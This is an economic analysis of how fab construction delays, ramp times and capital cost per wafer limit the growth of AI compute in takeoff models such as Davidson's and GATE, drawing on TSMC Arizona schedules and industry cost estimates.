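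Effective compute is the product of software, chip quality and the number of chips, so fast growth in one can make up for slow growth in another for a while. If software efficiency doubles in a year and the number of chips grows by a quarter, effective compute rises to two and a half times its earlier level. A long delay in building fabs then does little to slow growth, provided that software research can continue with the chips available. In the slides, Davidson lists a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible brake on software after full automation, and the time to build new fabs as a possible brake on hardware. If both apply, software progress would slow until more chips were produced.

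### What a fixed delay does to growth

A simple equation shows what a construction delay does to the production loop. Suppose that chip capacity K earns enough in a year to pay for new capacity of s × K, and that the owners reinvest all of it. The new capacity opens T years after they pay. The capacity that opens today therefore depends on how much they had T years ago:

yearly addition to K today = s × (K as it was T years ago)

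If capacity grows at a steady continuous rate r, then T years ago it was exp(−rT) times its present size. Substituting this gives:

r = s·exp(−rT)

With s = 1 a year and a two-year delay, r is 0.43 a year. Two years ago the owners had 43 percent of today's capacity, so their income at that time paid for additions equal to 43 percent of today's capacity a year.

| Reinvestment rate s | Growth with no delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay | Growth lost to a two-year delay |
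|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 76% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 89% |

A delay slows fast growth more than slow growth. With a two-year delay, income from two years ago pays for the capacity that opens today. That income was nearly as large as today's if the industry is growing slowly, but much smaller if it is growing fast. The delay therefore also limits how much growth can speed up. Raising s from 1 to 10 makes growth ten times faster without a delay, but only 2.6 times faster with a two-year delay. In a model where AI keeps making investment more profitable, the delay can turn runaway growth in chip production into growth that is only very fast.

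A two-year delay adds more years to a slow expansion than to a fast one, even though it lengthens the fast one by a larger proportion. With s = 0.3, a tenfold expansion takes 7.7 years without the delay and 11.5 years with it, so the delay adds 3.8 years. With s = 1, the delay more than doubles the time, from 2.3 years to 5.4, adding 3.1 years. To know how far slow chip supply moves the date of full automation, a reader needs the number of years added as well as the loss of growth.

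Depreciation makes the loss worse. If 30 percent of capacity wears out each year, growth with s = 1 is 0.70 without a delay and 0.28 with a two-year delay.

The equation can also be used to check Davidson's growth limit. To grow at 22 percent a year with a two-year delay, the industry has to order new capacity each year equal to about a third of what it already has, which seems demanding but possible. Growing at 72 percent with the same delay requires ordering three times its existing capacity each year. A modeller could defend 22 percent as a summary of an industry with construction delays, but 72 percent is much harder to defend because builders and toolmakers would have to take on so much work at once.

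The results above describe steady growth, but capacity grows unevenly at the start of a boom. Suppose the delay is two years and s jumps from 0.3 to 1 overnight. For the next two years capacity keeps growing at 0.20, because the owners had already ordered all the capacity that opens in that time. Growth then jumps to 0.67, falls below 0.4 over the following two years and eventually settles at 0.43. In Davidson's model, by contrast, chip production speeds up as soon as investors wake up.

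### Ordering before the demand arrives

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, models a business cycle in which new productive capital takes four quarters to complete. Firms spread the cost evenly over those quarters and can't change a project once it has begun, so they decide what to start by estimating how productive the economy will be when the project is finished. Kydland and Prescott also tried adjustment costs, the approach that GATE takes, and found that the results fitted post-war American data badly. A rising cost was therefore a poor substitute for a delay in that setting, but the evidence comes from ordinary booms and recessions across a whole economy and doesn't establish how one industry would behave in an AI boom.

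Paying in instalments reduces the delay's effect on growth, because the owners can use recent income for the later payments. If they spread the cost evenly over the construction period, the growth equation becomes r = ln(1 + sT)/T. With s = 1, this raises growth from 0.43 to 0.55 for a two-year delay, and from 0.35 to 0.46 for a three-year delay.

Foresight can offset more of the delay, but only if owners can spend more than their capacity earns. To grow at a rate of 1 per year despite a two-year delay, they must order today what they will need in two years, when their capacity will be e², or about 7.4, times as large. Those orders would cost 7.4 times their current income, or 20 times with a three-year delay. To keep growing at 0.3 per year with a two-year delay, they would need to spend only 1.8 times their income.

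Lenders and rich technology companies can cover such a difference while AI is a small part of the economy. They can't do so once AI produces most of the world's output, because there is no larger economy left to borrow from. Foresight can therefore cancel much of the delay early in the transition but very little near the end.

Ordering ahead is also risky. Suppose a chipmaker expects demand to grow at a rate of 1 for two years and orders 7.4 times its present capacity, but demand grows at 0.3. It ends up with about four times the capacity its customers need, in buildings and tools with few other uses. A chipmaker wary of this risk will order less capacity than its best forecast calls for, which affects supply in the same way as a longer delay.

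How much a delay would change a model's results thus depends on how its investors make decisions. GATE's planner knows the future and would respond to a two-year delay by ordering two years earlier, as far as world output allowed. Davidson's investors speed up their spending when AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and they never order ahead to meet later demand. That threshold is their only form of foresight, so a modeller who added a two-year delay could roughly cancel it by lowering the threshold until spending sped up two years sooner.

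In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent in about five years. If a fab takes three years to build, then of the income earned in that period, only the first two years' worth can pay for fabs that open before the end. Any other fabs that open by then would have to be ordered earlier, when AI can do less than 20 percent of the tasks.

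## How long fabs take: construction and ramp records

Estimates of the delay in building a new fab range from two to five years. Epoch AI used two years, based on average build times, to set GATE's timescale, while Davidson assumed two to five. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that a new fab takes three to five years to reach full output. Much of the difference arises because the figures cover different parts of a project.

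### From an empty site to full output

A chipmaker first needs a large site with almost no vibration, reliable electricity and, by some estimates, about five million gallons of water a day, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the United States, the chipmaker also needs environmental permits. Those under the Clean Air Act can take 12 to 18 months for a large project, though engineers can design the fab in the meantime.

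*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes three steps in building a TSMC fab. Contractors first lay the foundations and put up the steel frame and outer walls. Next, they install the cleanroom and the mechanical, electrical and piping systems. Finally, in a step called hookup, they connect the chipmaking tools to power, gases and other supplies. According to figures from the construction firm Exyte in Semiconductor Digest, a large fab has about 2,000 tools with some 50 connections each, or around 100,000 connections in total.

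Engineers then qualify the line by running test wafers through it and adjusting the tools until the chips are good enough for customers to accept. After that, volume production can begin. During the ramp, the chipmaker adds tools and raises the yield, the share of chips that work.

Many of these steps can overlap. A chipmaker can order tools while contractors are still pouring concrete, and it can sell wafers from the first line while installing the second. TSMC, for example, is expanding 2-nanometer production in several phases at two Taiwanese sites, as Wei described in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But tools can't go in until there is a cleanroom to hold them, and production can't start until the first line has every tool it needs to finish a wafer.

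A new process generation takes longer because the company must first develop the process. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Another 3-nanometer fab doesn't need the development years, so the shorter figures below apply to adding capacity for an existing process.

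### The record of 635 fabs

VerWey used World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to find 635 fabs that chipmakers built from scratch between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 1.9 years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes the time spent on land, design and early permits before construction, and the ramp after production starts.

| Region | Average days from start of construction to production |
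|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The 736-day figure covers all of the Americas, though people often quote it as the figure for the United States, as TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) does. The average for the United States alone rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In China the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, and the number of new fabs rose from 75 to 95.

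Taiwan built about the same number of fabs in each decade (27, 30 and 27), but its average construction time rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that builders get faster with practice. VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. But he counts from the start of construction, so permits can explain the 918 days only if they delayed work that was already under way.

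Very large fabs took about as long as the rest. Those designed for at least 100,000 wafer starts per month averaged 655 to 731 days, depending on the region (the United States had none). A chipmaker that wanted capacity quickly could therefore plan bigger fabs without adding much delay, if it could find the workers and tools.

VerWey's sample includes only fabs that were producing chips by December 2020, so it leaves out cancelled fabs and those still under construction then. A project that began in January 2019 counts only if it was producing chips within 23 months. This lowers the average time to production, though probably not by much. Suppose chipmakers start the same number of fabs every year for ten years, and half take 1.5 years and half take 3. The true average is 2.25 years, while the fabs producing by the end of the tenth year average 2.18, less than a month lower.

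Cancelled projects are a bigger problem for a modeller. A fab that never opens uses up money without adding capacity, and lengthening the build time represents that poorly. Some finished projects also took a long time because their owners were waiting for customers or subsidies. TrendForce reported in February 2024 that Samsung's Texas fab had slipped to 2025 for lack of a subsidy, and Intel's Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026. Such waiting makes the historical average build time longer than the work requires. Both cancellations and deliberate waiting should be rarer in an AI boom.

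VerWey's average also counts a small fab for older types of chips the same as a leading-edge fab, and it leaves out extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build.

### Fitting the figures together

A fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design until it can start producing wafers, according to Exyte, a firm that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. Semiconductor Digest reports that Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, gave these figures and compared them with one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months.

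Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwanese fabs, but this runs from permitting and design to handover, when the builder turns the facility over to the chipmaker. If tools still have to be installed after handover, the Taiwanese figure omits months that the American one includes, and Blaschitz's conclusion that the West takes twice as long is exaggerated. VerWey used the same start and end points everywhere and found that American fabs took only 1.4 times as long as Taiwanese ones in the 2010s.

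On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and one to two years to ramp. He didn't say when the building period starts.

| Source | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, world average | Start of construction | First production | 22 |
| VerWey, United States in the 2010s | Start of construction | First production | 30 |
| Exyte, Taiwan | Permitting and design | Handover | 19 |
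| Exyte, United States | Permitting and design | Ready to start wafers | 38 |
| Wei, building | Not stated | Start of ramp | 24 to 36 |
| Wei, ramp | Start of ramp | Full output | 12 to 24 |

These figures fit on one timeline that begins when the owner decides to build. Permits and design come first and take perhaps eight months in the United States. That is a crude estimate, the difference between Exyte's 38 months and VerWey's 30, which come from different samples. Construction and tool installation take another 22 months on average worldwide, or 30 for recent American fabs. Wei's two to three years fits the whole period from decision to first production. With his ramp time added, full output comes three to five years after the decision.

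In a model with a single fixed delay, the delay should run to about the midpoint of the ramp from first production to full output. If output rises evenly during the ramp, the fab eventually delivers as many wafers as one that opened at full capacity at that midpoint. Wei's figures are therefore equivalent to a single delay of 2.5 to 4 years. With a reinvestment rate of 1, the growth equation in the previous section gives growth of 0.43 a year for a two-year delay, 0.38 for 2.5 years and 0.30 for four years. The average delay between spending a dollar and getting output is shorter than 2.5 to 4 years, because equipment, which Exyte puts at more than 80 percent of a fab's capital cost, is installed late.

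### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC decided to build its first Arizona fab in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the project had seen five years of construction by July 2026, which means construction started in about 2021.

| Fab | Construction | Tools move in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began about 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024, after delays |
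| 2 | Complete by April 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Originally 2028, now third quarter of 2027 |
| 3 | Began 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (target), perhaps from 2028 |
| 4 | Site preparation by July 2026 | | |
| 5 | Began December 2026 | | |

The first fab took roughly four years from decision to volume production, and about two of those came after TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first tools. In February 2024 TrendForce described it as a year behind schedule. In July 2026, more than a year and a half after volume production began, Chen still described the fab as ramping up, although it was already contributing to profits. The time from decision through ramp-up has thus exceeded Wei's upper figure of five years. This was TSMC's first advanced fab abroad, so its later ones should be quicker.

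The second fab has gone faster, which is some evidence that pressure from customers can shorten a fab's schedule. In January 2026 Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had moved volume production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American clients had urged it to hurry. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027. The gain is between 3 and 17 months, depending on when in 2028 TSMC had meant to start. Some of it may be slack in a plan that TSMC made before demand was so strong.

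If the second fab stays on schedule, it will go from tool installation to volume production in a year or less, about half the time the first one took. TSMC had finished the building by April, about six months before the tools were due, so the shell didn't hold up production. The delay could have come from the cleanroom, the tool deliveries or a shortage of engineers to install the tools.

Sources give conflicting dates for the third fab. Construction began in 2025, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Focus Taiwan put tool installation in 2026, possibly confusing the third fab with the second, whereas Chen gives September 2027. TSMC's stated target is volume production by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). An investment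 weekly estimates in 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026) that the fab will start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. Both dates are compatible with tools arriving in September 2027, since production would then start in the second half of 2028 if installation goes as fast as in the second fab, or in autumn 2029 if it takes as long as in the first.

TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). At the ceremony, Wei told an audience that included the heads of Apple and AMD, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." By Wei's figures, the phase would start production between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029 and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

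### What money or AI could shorten

Governments could shorten the permit stage. Patel and colleagues estimate that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Taiwan sets a maximum time for some approvals. Singapore offers chipmakers industrial estates with power and roads in place, and finished buildings with chilled water and vibration control. In the United States, full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years across all kinds of projects in the 2010s, and VerWey worried that government subsidies might trigger such reviews for new fabs.

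Permits can also slow a working fab. Intel got a flexible air permit for its plant in Aloha, Oregon, that let it make 150 to 200 changes to tools and processes without seeking approval for each, which saved hundreds of business days. Still, faster American permits would add little to world supply over the next few years, because TSMC is putting 13 of its nearly 20 planned plants in Taiwan.

Building around the clock requires more people. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million working hours to build, which is about 10,000 people working full time for 20 months, or 20,000 for ten. The White House estimates that TSMC's whole Arizona expansion supports a little over 12,000 construction jobs. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* points out that American chipmakers also compete with housebuilders and other industries for electricians and other skilled workers. A rich AI company could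 outbid the housebuilders, but if several chipmakers sped up construction at once, they would mostly be hiring from one another.

Experience in building fabs is harder to buy, because some of it isn't recorded in the drawings. At an industry symposium covered by Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz said that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing shows, because the crews build fabs every day and already know it. An AI system that learned to plan fabs from those drawings would lack that information.

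Better planning has saved some time. McKinsey describes a digital control centre that tracked one fab project's progress and risks and cut eight weeks from its schedule, about 5 percent of Exyte's total for an American fab. It also recommends software that compares schedules and combinations of crews and equipment within the site's physical constraints, a task that seems well suited to AI. But McKinsey notes in the same article that suppliers have delivered important electrical and mechanical systems late even when builders ordered them well in advance. Exyte promotes "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab before it is built, but the savings it reports are in energy and operating costs, not construction time.

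A chipmaker can also build shells before it has the demand to fill them. Exyte estimates that the facility costs $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion, so the owner can postpone most of the spending until orders arrive. Intel finished the shell of its Fab 62 in Arizona some time ago, but it began installing tools only in autumn 2026 and expects the fab to operate before the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. This schedule and those of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs suggest that a chipmaker with an empty shell still needs one to two years to start production.

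Wei, asked in April whether TSMC would build cleanrooms ahead of time, said only that it was speeding up both cleanroom construction and tool purchases. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers, which frees space for leading-edge work. Reusing this space is quicker than building on an empty site, but a company has a limited number of old fabs to close.

Empty fab shells add capacity only if there are tools to put in them. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, because it plans with its suppliers well in advance. That statement covers only TSMC's own plans. An expansion several times as large would run into the limited supply of EUV tools.

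The ramp depends mostly on how fast engineers can raise yields. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues consider this less impressive than it sounds, because TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for more than two years and most of the early Arizona chips were small. They measured around 100 square millimetres, compared with nearly 800 for a large Nvidia processor, and a single defect ruins much less silicon on a wafer of small chips. Even so, the Arizona yields are good evidence that a company can copy a mature process to a new site without relearning it.

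Copying an existing fab doesn't always go well. WaferTech, the joint venture through which TSMC built its first American fab in the 1990s, took four years to reach normal operation. In Arizona, an outage at a gas supplier's plant sent impure gas into TSMC's fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. AI might help engineers find the causes of such faults and of low yields sooner. But it couldn't shorten each trial, because test wafers have to go through hundreds of steps before anyone can measure the result.

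Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip factory project of Tesla and SpaceX, will test how far a determined newcomer can shorten construction and ramp times. When Wei said in April 2026 that there are no shortcuts, he was answering an analyst's question about this project, which had recently been announced. Musk plans to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer. On that schedule, a company that has never run a fab would go from announcement to volume production in less than three years. If Terafab meets the date, that would be a strong reason to shorten the delay in a model, unless TSMC ends up running the plant, which the two sides have discussed.

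## What capacity costs: capital per wafer at the leading edge

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC's 2-nanometer site in Kaohsiung will cost NT$1.5 trillion, or $45.2 billion. The site will hold five chipmaking plants, but TSMC didn't announce how many wafers they will process, so the total alone is of little use to a modeller. To compare projects, analysts divide a fab's capital cost by its capacity in thousands of wafer starts per month. For example, a $20 billion fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month costs $400 million per thousand monthly wafer starts.

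### Cost by generation

When TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its 5-nanometer plant in Tainan, it expected to invest more than NT$500 billion in three phases that would together process over a million wafers a year (TSMC, 2018). *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) converts this to about $17 billion, which works out to $204 million per thousand wafer starts per month. The model in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* gives $201 million, close enough that CSET may have used the same announcement.

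Other estimates are higher. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at 5 nanometers and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometers. The consultancy IBS estimates $20 billion for 3 nanometers and $28 billion for 2, according to Tom's Hardware (*Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). *Semiconductor Equipment Primer*, from the investment newsletter Crack the Market, gives lower figures for both 5 and 2 nanometers.

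| Generation | CSET | Bajarin | IBS, from Tom's Hardware | Crack the Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 135 | | | |
| 10 nm | 158 | | | |
| 7 nm | 171 | | | |
| 5 nm | 201 | 320 | | 160 |
| 3 nm | | | 400 | |
| 2 nm | | 560 to 600 | 560 | 350 |

*Millions of dollars per thousand wafer starts per month.*

The newsletter's figure may cover only equipment, since 80 percent of CSET's $201 million is $161 million. Even so, the estimated levels differ by a factor of nearly two. The estimates differ less on the increase from 5 to 2 nanometers, which is a factor of 1.75 to 1.9 in Bajarin's figures and 2.2 in the newsletter's.

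Kaohsiung doesn't establish the capital cost of capacity, because the estimate depends on how many wafers each phase handles. If each handles about 28,000 a month, like a phase of Fab 18, the site costs $325 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. A cost of $560 million would imply only about 16,000 wafers a month per phase.

Patel and Ahmad compared TSMC's first two Arizona fabs and found that capital per wafer rose by 38 to 55 percent from the previous generation to 3 nanometers. Applying that increase to the Fab 18 figure gives $280 million to $316 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. The Arizona totals are a poor guide to the absolute amount. TSMC (2022) announced $40 billion for more than 600,000 wafers a year, or up to $800 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. But Patel and Ahmad point out that TSMC's original Arizona budget covered all spending from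 2021 to 2029, whereas the Fab 18 figure covered only the initial build.

### Why the cost rises

A fab needs more tools when it processes more wafers or when each wafer needs more steps. *How to Think About Rising WFE Intensity* (Bajikar, 2022) makes this distinction for the toolmaker Applied Materials, which profits from both. Suppose an EUV machine can make 100,000 exposures a month. It can process about 5,300 wafers if each needs 19 exposures, but only 4,000 if each needs 25.

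The first version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process had about 25 EUV layers, nearly double the number at 5 nanometers. TSMC cut this to about 19 in the version that most customers use. A chipmaker can therefore lower the capital cost within a generation by simplifying the process, although TSMC gave up some density to do so. At 2 nanometers the number of EUV machines per wafer rises again, and IBS cites this as the cause of the $8 billion increase.

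The machines are also getting more expensive. A standard EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The next type, High-NA EUV, which prints finer patterns, costs about $500 million before tariffs, according to Hutcheson in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*.

Chipmakers are also starting to put the wires that supply power on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. They have to flip the wafer, bond it to a support and grind it thin before they can work on the back. In *Clash of the Foundries*, Patel and Koch (2024) estimate that this increases the number of layers by up to 20 percent, and that a single critical layer in a very large fab can require tools worth a few hundred million dollars.

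At the last major transition, chipmakers could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment, according to Bajarin, but he expects far less reuse at the newest generations because the transistors and the power wiring have both changed. If he is right, converting an old line will save less money than it did before, and chipmakers will be able to use less of their existing equipment to expand capacity.

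### Does the cost of a fab double every four years?

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), which is growth of 19 percent a year. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, credited the law to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board.

TSMC's announcements provide a rough test of Rock's law. In 2018 TSMC expected the first three phases of Fab 18 to cost about NT$167 billion each. In late 2022 it put the total for eight phases at more than NT$1.86 trillion, which leaves about NT$272 billion for each of the other five if the first three kept to their budget. The Kaohsiung phases announced in 2025 average NT$300 billion. The cost of a phase therefore rose by a factor of 1.8 in just over seven years, a pace at which it would double every eight and a half years. Rock's law would have predicted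 a factor of 3.5 over the same period.

Rock's law fits much better if the whole site counts as one fab. Fab 18 began as a NT$500 billion project and Kaohsiung is a NT$1.5 trillion one, which implies that the cost of a site doubles every four and a half years. But much of that increase comes from building five phases instead of three, so a modeller who applied Rock's law to the cost of capacity would mistake extra capacity for a rise in the cost of each unit.

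Capital per thousand wafer starts has also risen more slowly than the law predicts. It doubled about every eight years between 16 and 5 nanometers in CSET's figures, and every six to seven years between 5 and 2 nanometers in Bajarin's. The newsletter's figures give a doubling time of about five years.

### Dearer wafers, denser chips

In CSET's model, the capacity to process one 5-nanometer wafer per year costs $16,746, and one finished wafer sells for $16,988. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the first pays for tools that work for years, while the second is a selling price that covers some of those tools' depreciation, materials, staff and profit.

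Wafer prices can also rise much faster than capital costs. In CSET's figures, capital cost per wafer of yearly capacity is 49 percent higher at 5 nanometers than at 16, but the 2020 wafer price is more than four times the roughly $4,000 price at 16 nanometers. This is partly because chipmakers had already written off most of the equipment on the older lines.

For decades chip buyers didn't mind more expensive wafers, because each new generation fitted many more transistors (the switches that make up a chip) onto the same area. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that expensive fabs had actually helped to lower the cost per transistor. By 2020 that cost had largely stopped falling. CSET calculated that a large graphics chip would cost $233 at 7 nanometers and $238 at 5. The wafer prices imply that the 7-nanometer version takes up about 1.8 times the area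 of the 5-nanometer one, so the gain in density roughly offset the higher wafer price.

Patel and Ahmad found a similar balance between density and wafer cost at 3 nanometers. In the best case, density rises by 56 percent and wafer cost by 35 percent, so a transistor costs 87 percent as much as before (1.35/1.56). They call this the weakest improvement in over 50 years. Most designs gain only about 30 percent in density, partly because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. Without design changes, a transistor in these chips would cost 4 percent more.

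Analysts disagree about when the decline in cost per transistor ended. Milind Shah of Google presented data at an industry conference showing that the cost has been flat since 28 nanometers, 3DTested reported. Bajarin thinks it is now rising. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nanometers and about $11 at A16, TSMC's process with power wiring on the back of the chip. The model is proprietary, and he trusts the trend it shows more than the dollar figures. IBS's wafer prices also suggest an increase, rising by half from 3 to 2 nanometers, to $30,000. Another projection that Tom's Hardware cites is $25,000. At that price, a density gain of only 25 percent would keep cost per transistor flat.

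On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC said that its upcoming A14 process would fit nearly 20 percent more transistors onto a chip than its 2-nanometer process. Cost per transistor will fall only if the cost per wafer rises by less than that.

### Why doubled construction costs add only a fifth

Excluding equipment, a fab of a given size costs at least twice as much to build in the United States and Europe as in Taiwan, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. The main reasons are shorter working hours and regulations that lead to costlier designs. Equipment prices are much the same everywhere.

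Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion, with $16 billion for equipment and $4 billion for construction. In Arizona, construction would cost $8 billion and equipment would still cost $16 billion, for a total of $24 billion, which is 20 percent more. Exyte also puts the gap in total investment at about 20 percent.

Tariffs on tools would change this. Hutcheson calculated that the tariffs announced in April 2025 would raise the price of a High-NA machine from $500 million to $604 million. If all equipment prices rose by the same proportion, the increase would add 17 percent of a Taiwanese fab's total cost to the cost of an American fab, nearly as much as doubled construction costs add.

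The gap in the cost of making a wafer is smaller still. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts it at under 10 percent for two new, identical fabs, because equipment makes up well over two thirds of the cost of a wafer and labour less than 2 percent. The same cost model shows Arizona wafers costing more than twice as much as Taiwanese ones. Hutcheson, who wrote both articles, explains that this compares a new American fab with Fab 18, where TSMC has already written off much of the early cost. The comparison between two new fabs is the right one for a model of expansion, since extra capacity has to be new.

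According to Patel and colleagues, profit margins at TSMC's WaferTech fab in the 1990s stayed 20 to 25 percent below those in Taiwan for identical products. Still, a modeller can probably treat the cost of leading-edge capacity as roughly the same worldwide and include regional differences only in the construction delay.

### From a fab to an accelerator

IBS's 3-nanometer fab costs $20 billion and can process 600,000 wafers a year. Converting wafers into accelerators requires the number of usable dies per wafer. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* reported that CSET assumed 71.4 dies per wafer for a die of 610 square millimetres. About 89 dies of that size would fit on a wafer, so CSET's figure probably already excludes defective ones. For Nvidia's largest dies, which are nearly 800 square millimetres, 50 usable dies per wafer is a reasonable round number.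 An accelerator built like Blackwell needs two of these dies.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital cost of the fab | $20 billion |
| Wafers a year | 600,000 |
| Usable dies per wafer | 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 25 |
| Accelerators a year | 15 million |
| Capital cost of capacity for one accelerator a year | $1,330 |
| Capital cost per accelerator, spread over five years | $270 |

An H100 sells for about $30,000, the price used in GATE, and a newer accelerator with two dies probably sells for more. The fab's capital cost per accelerator is around 1 percent of the selling price. With IBS's 2-nanometer fab, the last figure in the table rises to about $370.

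The example leaves out the factories that make and attach the memory. TSMC spends 70 to 80 percent of its capital budget on advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, masks and other items, so packaging probably adds less than a third to the capital cost. Memory fabs could add more. But even if the two together doubled the capital cost and each wafer yielded only 10 accelerators, the capacity to make one accelerator a year would cost $6,700, less than a quarter of the price of one accelerator.

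### Money or time?

At these prices AI companies could easily afford more fabs. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI chips at around 75%, so a designer makes a gross profit of about $22,500 on each $30,000 of sales. The gross profit on three weeks of the fab's output would pay for the fab.

But the chip's designer earns that profit, while the chipmaker pays for the fab. At IBS's price of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would take in $800 per accelerator and $12 billion a year. Recovering the fab's $20 billion cost would take 20 months of sales at full output, and longer after paying for materials, power and staff. If demand fell soon after the fab opened, TSMC would lose money on an investment that had looked very profitable to its customers.

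Chipmakers are cautious about expanding even when they have the cash. TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, enough for five such fabs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists long lead times, high capital costs and the industry's history of overbuilding as reasons for caution (CNAS 2026). Wei told analysts in July that he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He also ruled out raising prices four- or fivefold, saying his customers couldn't survive it, so TSMC forgoes much of the reward for the expansion it has to risk money on.

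In the growth equation for a fixed delay, s is the new capacity that a year's income can pay for, as a share of existing capacity. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on capital, according to Conversable Economist. The example fab has $12 billion of annual revenue on $20 billion of capital, so at that rate of spending s is between 0.18 and 0.3. If all the gross profit on the accelerators went into new fabs instead, s would be about 17.

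| Who pays for new fabs | s | Growth with no delay | Growth with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker, from 30% of its revenue | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Chipmaker, from 50% of its revenue | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AI chip designers, from all their gross profit | 17 | 17 | 1.3 |

Money limits growth more than the delay does when the chipmaker pays for fabs from its own sales, but when AI profits fund them, the delay removes over 90 percent of the growth. The growth rate in the last row is far too high to be a forecast, because accelerator prices would collapse and toolmakers would run out of machines long before the industry grew that fast. Still, it suggests that the delay would become the main limit if AI companies paid for fabs directly or guaranteed to buy the output.

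This is a recent change. In 2022 TSMC expected the wafers from its first two Arizona fabs to go into products worth more than $40 billion, or about $67,000 per wafer. A wafer that yields 25 accelerators at $30,000 each goes into products worth $750,000.

### What a single price-performance number hides

Davidson's model and GATE both base the cost of compute on price-performance, although GATE adds an extra cost for fast purchases. Neither includes a separate price for the capacity to make chips.

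A single ratio of spending to accelerators can't represent both buying accelerators and building a fab. $20 billion buys a single batch of 667,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. A fab built for the same sum produces nothing for about three years. It can then make 15 million accelerators a year for as long as its tools last, although each one still needs materials, memory and packaging.

The ratio also combines cost with profit. If a shortage doubles the price of accelerators, measured price-performance halves, even though the fabs are making as many chips as before. GATE's planner has no reason to pay Nvidia's margin, because it could have the chips made at cost. If cost is a quarter of the price, GATE's starting list price is four times what the planner would need to pay.

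A modeller could instead keep the fab and the chip apart:

new yearly wafer capacity, after the delay = spending on fabs / capital cost per wafer of yearly capacity

yearly output of compute = wafers a year × accelerators per wafer × operations per accelerator

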